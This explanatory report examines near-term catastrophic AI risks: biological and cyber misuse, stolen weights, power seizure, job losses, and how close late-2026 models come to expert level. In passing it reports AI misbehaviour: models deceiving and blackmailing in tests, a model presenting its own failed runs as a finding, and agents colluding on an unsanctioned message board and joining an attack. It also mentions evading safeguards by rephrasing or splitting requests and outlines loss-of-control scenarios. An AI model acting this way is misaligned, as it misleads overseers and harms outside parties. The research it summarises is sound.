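# Near-term catastrophic risks from highly capable AI models: misuse, stolen model weights, government abuse and economic shocks

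## What is a Nobel-level model, and which catastrophes could it bring?

Near-term catastrophic risks from AI are the large-scale harms that could follow soon after AI models match or exceed top human experts in most intellectual fields. They include biological attacks and cyberattacks that small groups carry out with a model's help, theft of the model itself, abuse by governments against other states or their own citizens, sudden job losses, and the concentration of economic power. Most of these can happen even if the model is perfectly obedient and has no aims of its own. Someone may give it harmful orders, or thousands of employers may give sensible orders that together put millions out of work.

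"Nobel-level model" is shorthand for what Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, calls "powerful AI". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, repeats a definition he first gave in 2024. It has six parts:

1. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet), so it can order materials or direct an experiment, and it does this better than the most capable humans.
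3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and does them alone, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one.

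Amodei summarizes a Nobel-level model as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026, he thought such a model could be one or two years away, or considerably further. The next section covers how close the models of late 2026 come.

The fifth property, the ability to run many copies at high speed, matters as much as the first. One copy at human speed would add one outstanding scientist to a world that already has a great many. But training a second human virologist takes as long as training the first, while making a second copy of a model takes only as long as loading a file. The supply of chips now limits work that the supply of experts used to limit, including break-ins and office work as well as research. Speed matters most where someone has to react. Amodei imagines a national security adviser facing a new country of 50 million geniuses that takes ten cognitive actions for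 every one of ours. He also notes that a model may have to wait for the physical world. Cells grow at their own pace however fast the experimenter thinks, so speed probably counts for more in software than in a laboratory.

### The file and the computers that run it

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and training repeatedly adjusts these weights to improve the model's outputs. The trained weights hold what the model can do. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries. The resulting weights are stored in a file. If a model has a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, the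 file is 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Running a trained model is called inference, and inference compute is the computing power it takes. The chips used for it, called accelerators, sit in racks in data centres. A rack of 72 current Nvidia chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold that file many times over, so a fairly small organisation could run one copy, but running millions of copies takes a data centre.

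How many millions? A rough answer needs three inputs:

*human-equivalent workers = accelerators × tokens per second from each ÷ tokens per second of human thought*

A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the speed of human thought at 380 words a minute. That is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second.

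The output per chip comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Epoch modelled how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, and calibrated the result against 111 benchmark runs of its near-identical predecessor. The world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, the total falls to 500 million, because the model has to process information from all the preceding text to generate each new token.

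Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the computing power of one data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. If one Blackwell chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, a common rule of thumb, Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 560,000 Blackwell chips.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second per chip | Human-equivalent workers at one site |
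|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 400 million |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 120 million |
| 128,000 | 150 | 10 million |

The top row is optimistic. Work that lasts for days, and requires keeping track of files and earlier steps, looks more like the bottom two rows. The calculation also assumes that a model's token is worth as much as a human's, which is probably wrong. On software tasks that take a person an hour, Epoch AI found that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, used 100,000 to a million tokens, while a person would think through about 30,000. Correcting for that cuts the bottom row to between 300,000 and 3 million workers. A Nobel-level model might also be bigger and slower to run than Kimi K2.6. If each token took ten times as much computing power, the low end would drop to 30,000.

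But other factors increase how much work models can do. They can run around the clock, which triples their daily output, and Epoch AI expects the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. In autumn 2025, Epoch's own estimate for OpenAI as a whole was 7 million digital workers on the tasks its models could then do, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

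This estimate is very rough, spanning three or four orders of magnitude, but it may be good enough here because even the low end is large compared with the relevant human populations. *Counting AGIs*, an essay that attempts a similar count, estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers are behind current AI progress. Adding thirty thousand tireless Nobel-level models would change that field, but the same number spread across the whole labour market would have little noticeable effect. It would therefore take far fewer copies to run a research programme or a hacking campaign than to cause mass unemployment.

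Amodei's figure for speed looks less secure than his figure for the number of copies. In the spring of 2026, commercial services delivered about 30 to 60 tokens a second to each user. That is four to seven times the speed of human thought, below his estimate of 10 to 100 times. Models read much faster than they write, though, and developers can increase speed by serving fewer users at once. At 35 tokens a second, the bottom row of the table corresponds to about 2.4 million copies running in parallel.

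### Who can run a model, and what restrains it

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The leading American developers mostly keep their frontier models' weights on servers they control and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers keep back the training code and data. Publication can't be undone, but it lets researchers examine the model, poorer countries and small firms build on it, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists the spreading of power as a benefit, and says open-weight models lag the best closed models by only several months. If that lag holds, an equally capable model will be free to download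 within about a year of the first Nobel-level model, unless developers decide not to publish one.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some are built into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that screen inputs and outputs, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Developers combine several safeguards because none is reliable alone, and users still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. If the weights are published or stolen, the filters and account monitoring remain on the developer's servers and don't cover the copies. Trained refusals are copied with the weights, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training can remove them.

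### Two lists of risks

Amodei lists five things the national security adviser should fear from the country of geniuses. The country might have hostile aims of its own, which he calls autonomy risks. It might obey anyone who wants to cause destruction, including terrorists. A dictator or a rogue company might control it and use it to seize power. It might trade peacefully but still cause mass unemployment or radically concentrate wealth. Finally, the rapid arrival of so much new technology might have destabilising indirect effects.

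Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which they cover in eight sections. The two schemes only partly match.

| Harm | In Amodei's list | In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Misuse for destruction | Malicious use |
| A state or company seizing power | Misuse for seizing power | No section |
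| A model acting against its developers | Autonomy risks | Malfunctions (loss of control) |
| Mass unemployment | Economic disruption | Systemic risks (labour market) |
| Concentration of wealth | Economic disruption | A passage within the labour market section |
| Scams, blackmail, fake intimate images | No heading | Malicious use |
| Invented facts, faulty code | No heading | Malfunctions (reliability) |
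| Weakened human judgement | Indirect effects, at most | Systemic risks (human autonomy) |

The two lists leave out different risks because they have different purposes. Amodei starts from a model far beyond today's and looks for threats to civilisation, so he leaves out everyday fraud and ordinary software errors. Bengio and colleagues review published evidence, and more has been published on scams than on coups. In 2026 they also narrowed their scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Still, the lack of a section on seizing power is a large gap in a survey meant for governments.

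A third scheme groups risks differently because it sorts them by what they damage. It comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China. The five areas are crime and misuse, the reliability of information, critical systems, social structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. A model that teaches someone to make a weapon could fall under the first area or the last. The scheme excludes military uses, so it leaves out most of the ways one state might use AI against another.

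None of the three has a heading for the theft of model weights, which is reasonable because stolen weights harm only their owner until someone runs them. Theft still matters to nearly every row of the table, because it changes who has the model and which safeguards apply.

Loss of control means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, in ways they cannot stop. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the model can undermine human control, it tends to do so, and its deployment gives it the opportunity. This tendency can come from a badly chosen training goal or from learning the wrong lesson from a good one. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this active kind of loss of control from a passive kind,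 in which people hand over so many decisions that they lose control without any model resisting. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others think models will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem first. Amodei considers the risk real because training is unpredictable and models have already shown deception and blackmail in tests, but he rejects the view that the way models learn makes disaster inevitable. The other harms on the list can happen without loss of control, though it can contribute to them.

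### What counts as a catastrophe

The law has numbers for this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of several ways:

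- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawful federal government activity is exempt. New York and Illinois have since also passed frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A bill that Anthropic proposed in October 2026 uses the same two numbers, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine *The New American*.

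Fifty casualties is a low threshold compared with the toll of an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions. But the definition is narrow in other respects. On its face, it excludes a cyberattack that human criminals supervise closely, no matter how much damage the attack does.

A labour shock would not meet any part of the statute's test. Losing a job is neither death nor injury, and lost wages are not property damage. The losses would come from many separate, lawful decisions by employers rather than a single incident, and none of the causes listed in the statute covers them. Yet if a million people lost jobs paying $60,000 a year and were out of work for a year, they would lose $60 billion in wages, sixty times the statute's threshold. A seizure of power could also fall outside the test if it involved no violence.

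One argument for the narrow definition is that SB 53 puts duties on developers, who can test whether a model helps with a weapon but cannot test before release what employers will do with it. Another is that unemployment differs in kind from a massacre. It comes with productivity gains, and Bengio and colleagues note that earlier waves of automation brought serious hardship to displaced workers but strong wage growth for many in the longer run. That is a good reason to weigh the two separately, but a weaker reason to leave job losses off the list. The historical recovery depended on new work that people could do better or more cheaply than machines, and millions of copies of a model that meets Amodei's definition would compete for much of any new work too. Qiao and colleagues use a looser test, without numbers, that asks whether consequences are widespread and difficult to reverse. A large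 enough labour shock or a bloodless seizure of power could meet it, but so could many slower social changes, and someone still has to judge how widespread and how hard to reverse the consequences must be.

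## How close are the models of late 2026 to that level?

The strongest models on public sale in early December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They meet some of Amodei's six properties much better than others. Claude has helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, yet neither model can do the ordinary work of a small research institute without someone correcting it.

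### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis itself, not an easier statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

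Alpöge chose the direction of the work. He began in an easier area of mathematics and later moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims made for AI, says he thinks current models could not have managed without those months of expert guidance. Marcus is right about the guidance, and Claude's need for it counts against calling it a Nobel-level model, which would work alone. That need is less reassuring about misuse, because a hostile state can supply its own experts.

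OpenAI's results of October 2026 are better evidence of what a model does without guidance. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and then posted 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on about 370 of the problems. That is a success rate of only about 9%, but human mathematicians had left these problems unsolved. *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt (Torres, 2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them.

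Two later results settled much bigger questions. Multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, though many researchers had expected 2, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). On December 4 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The main result has a proof in Lean.

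On some problems, AI has so far added labour but no breakthrough. Konstantin Kakaes describes one in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Between August and November 2026, searchers using AI went through roughly 10 billion billion curves and raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody, human or machine, seems to have an idea for deciding whether ranks have an upper limit. The Riemann proof came out on November 20, the day after the column, so it would be unwise to infer a general limit from one unsolved problem.

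Results in mathematics may overstate the models' ability in other fields, because a computer can easily check a mathematical answer and a developer can train on the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the same methods to work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. On this view, the open question is how much of biology, strategy or business can be tested as easily as a proof.

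### Benchmarks and real work

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Each one is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of the predecessor to GPT-6.2 Astra, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

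*expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))*

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its index, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. It soon found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5 after 15 months, whereas the trend since September 2024, about 14 points a year, would have given a gain of 17 or 18. Scores can change a little as new results come in; for example, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had put GPT-6 Astra at 166. The index has no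 score for a human expert or a Nobel laureate, so it measures the speed of progress better than the distance to that level. The overall score also hides differences between subjects. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167.

Epoch AI has also tested the models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) set them tasks such as planning a research project, analysing data and designing a graphic, and marked the output by employee standards. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. At that level, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back on every task.

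Most of the failures were errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's house style. Both did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding. The newer models still fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard.

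The tasks came from one organisation, so they are a narrow sample, and the people who graded them had a stake in the results because the models might replace them. Still, the tasks are closer than competition problems to the work an employer or a criminal would want done, and the results are evidence against the claim that current models match top experts "across most relevant fields".

### Working alone, with tools and in teams

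Models are closer to that level in computer use than in judgement. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary desktop, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes a task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Amodei's definition requires a model to operate a computer better than the most capable humans, and a model that fails more than a quarter of the time does not yet do that.

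The length of the tasks a model can complete on its own is usually measured by the time a skilled person would need for them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the best model of early 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 50 minutes, and that this length had doubled roughly every seven months. Three more doublings would bring it to almost seven hours by December 2026. Actual progress looks at least that fast. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A human project with the same aim had started in 2024 with five years of funding, so the task would take people years, though this is again a field where the computer catches every mistake.

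Models are weakest at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept only its own notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk to a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on the toy piano task. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

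Robots are also improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months. Robots are still slow and expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra took four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder, while a BMW production line allows 37 seconds for loading a part, according to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). Loading a dishwasher is a harder test than Amodei's definition requires, though, because much laboratory equipment is controlled by software and doesn't need hands.

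Running many copies is mainly a question of money. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on one set of benchmarks. That is about $35 an hour for each copy, so ten thousand copies working a 40-hour week would cost about $14 million at list prices, which a large company or a state can afford but a small gang can't.

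The copies can also cooperate, sometimes without anyone asking them to. The evaluator METR found that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a security test, and about 700 joined an attack on another company. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams checked less and ignored problems more often than a single agent did, though naming one agent as safety lead helped.

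### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If models speed up AI research, the remaining gaps could close faster than past trends suggest. Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether this is happening. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building successor models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

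Both accounts could be true. If coding takes 40% of a research project and AI makes coding five times faster, the project takes 60% + 8% = 68% of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The gain is smaller still if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, and harder problems could offset it, leaving the trend in the index unchanged. Newer models may also have changed the situation in the six weeks between the two accounts. But only the October account came with measurements, and a lab's leaders have commercial reasons to talk up their models. The evidence better supports the view that AI contributes a lot to the work but has not yet clearly changed its pace.

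### The forecasts so far

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI, described in terms close to Amodei's definition, in late 2026 or early 2027. As of late 2026, the forecast is right about mathematics but so far wrong about most other fields. Amodei also predicted that month that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The industry as a whole moved more slowly. Google DeepMind's 88% figure also suggests that the share of code is a weak measure, because a model can write nearly all the code while a person still directs it.

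OpenAI did better by its own assessment. In October 2025 it set itself the goal of having an AI research "intern" by September 2026. When it released GPT-6 Astra that September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model was the intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

Outside forecasters, by contrast, underestimated the pace of progress. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the Riemann proof they still expected one around 2035. In January 2026, Amodei estimated that models would reach this level in one or two years, or considerably longer, and it is too early to tell which. Results from 2026 make one or two years credible for subjects where answers are easy to check. The date is still very uncertain for work that depends on judgement, because models score 65% on Epoch's tasks, although the models available in February 2026 failed every task in an earlier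 Epoch trial.

### Would slow adoption buy time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against expecting sudden harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on them, and the adoption of those products across the economy. They argue that most of the impact, good or bad, comes with adoption, which is limited by how fast people and institutions can change and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They expect the transformation to take decades, which leaves time to build defences.

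Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this argument. Models get near-perfect benchmark scores but still produce work that Epoch would reject. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) finds that AI's effects are very uneven across the economy and says that many tasks cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2. However, adoption can jump once the quality is sufficient. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The argument applies most directly to jobs, since employers must adopt a model before it can replace anyone.

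It applies much less well to misuse. An attacker is a single adopter with no regulator, customers or quality department. The rank records show how little institutional change a capable person needs. Samuel Li, who works in chip engineering at Samsung and does number theory on the side, became one of the leading searchers within months. Unreliability is also less of a problem for an attacker than for an employer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and failures are independent and do the attacker little harm, a thousand attempts give a better than 99.9% chance of at least one success. Those assumptions are reasonable for some kinds of hacking but much less so for laboratory work, where each failure uses up weeks and materials and may attract attention.

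Narayanan and Kapoor respond that defenders have the same models, and that society should put its main defences at the targets of attacks instead of relying on models to refuse harmful requests. This is sound advice, but the defenders are often hospitals, utilities and government offices, the kind of slow adopters their own argument describes.

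## Could a model help a small group make a biological weapon?

Very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. Amodei argues that the skill and the wish to kill may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill large numbers of people seldom has the patience for that training. A model that could guide the loner through the work would remove this protection. Amodei worries about biological weapons more than any other means of destruction that a model could give a small group, because a contagious agent could kill millions and is hard to defend against.

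An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose one person in 10 million wants to cause a pandemic, which is 800 people worldwide, and one in 100,000 has the ability. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If a model extends the ability to one person in 100, the expected number rises a thousandfold to 8, even though no more people want to cause a pandemic than before.

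The pattern has exceptions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum also tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin but killed no one with either, so even an organised and determined group could fail at the biology.

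Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people would try, however easy it became. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months, even with a model's help. He replies that terrorists with a cause can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and that even if the motive is rare, one attacker is enough. He still thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as many people are able to carry one out. The objection seems strongest for loners, who would gain the most skill from a model but are the least likely to persist, and it is much weaker for groups like Aum Shinrikyo.

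### Where an attempt can fail

An attack has four broad stages: planning, acquiring the agent and materials, producing enough of the agent, and releasing it. All four have to work:

*chance of success = planning × acquisition × production × release*

Each term in the formula is the chance of completing that stage after completing the earlier ones. A model can therefore raise a group's overall chance most by helping with the stage where the group is most likely to fail. If the group already has an 80% chance of making a workable plan, perfect advice on planning can multiply its overall chance by only 1.25. Raising a 2% chance of success at the production stage to 100% would multiply it by 50.

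The main obstacle at the production stage is a lack of tacit skill, which is knowledge that people pick up by practice and rarely write down, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or notice that cells look unhealthy. This is also the main obstacle at the acquisition stage if the group has to make the agent itself. Release has practical difficulties too. Evidence about planning is easy to collect, but it is a poor guide to the stages where most attempts would fail.

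### What written tests have found

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task from having the model. Anthropic ran a small uplift trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In its system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic reported average scores of 63% with Opus 4 and 25% without a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no such trial by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or four other developers.

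Amodei writes that mid-2025 models were perhaps "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas. If that estimate is based on this trial, it claims more than the trial supports, because a plan that scores two and a half times as many marks isn't necessarily two and a half times as likely to work.

The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 comes closer to laboratory work. Its questions, many with images, are about what went wrong in an experiment or how to fix it. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. They could use any resource except a language model or a colleague. The best model, OpenAI's o3, beat 94% of them. The expert score looks low because a question counts only if the person marks every statement in it correctly. With five statements per question, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly gets about 22% of questions right, and someone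 who judges 90% correctly gets 59%. So the models' lead in underlying knowledge is smaller than their lead in scores.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models add anything to what is already public by giving its control group internet access. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, some with a model and some without, and 47 people with technical backgrounds took on longer computational tasks. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models.

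The sample was small and participants knew which condition they were in, but the effect is too large to dismiss on those grounds. At least for written problems, models add to what people can do with a search engine.

### What happened in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work points to a much smaller effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the research organisation Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Their only instruction was in safety and the basic use of language models. Their five tasks used harmless materials to model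 the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

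The trial had nine successes in total, so its main result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial does not prove that models gave no help, but a fourfold benefit like the one in the written study looks unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

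The two kinds of test probably disagreed because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice at the bench may not know which facts matter or what to ask next, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. In the trial, models often recommended incorrect materials, so people with models submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right things. Two in five of them never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think them less useful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

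The two studies also covered different kinds of attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker before they test a model, including the person's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, facilities, money and time. The Active Site trial covered a lone novice with a laboratory already set up and stocked, which a real novice would lack. A real group might include a biologist, who could spot many of the models' mistakes.

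The trial partly supports the objection that laboratory skill is the real barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Participants did much worse on the later tasks, one of which required choosing the right materials and working out a design. Some of the difficulty that seems to come from manual skill therefore comes from intellectual work, which models have become better at since 2025.

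### The models of late 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the fullest recent assessment. Mythos is the same model as Fable, but it has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the new-weapons threshold if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the known-weapons threshold. It has concluded that the model has not reached the new-weapons threshold.

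Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and 81% and 87% on two longer virology design tasks. Biologists who tried to plan an attack with it gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given a model a 4, which means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. Some of the doses and yields the model gave turned out to be guesses. It also made errors of scale and told users that real obstacles were not a problem until they challenged it. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to question the model caught more of its mistakes. This fits the laboratory trial and suggests that an amateur currently gets less help from the same model than a trained biologist does.

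That makes help for trained people more worrying. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists and language-model specialists planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those with general biologists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar results for the November model. Of 16 people working on a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they needed the model to finish in 16 hours. Graders thought the task would have taken 15 working days without the model, so it may have sped up the work about sevenfold. But no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

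Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 stays below the new-weapons threshold, but complains that nobody knows what score would put a model above it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to have independent groups assess the risk. Both recommendations are reasonable, since the company that sells the model also decides whether it is too dangerous to sell without further restrictions.

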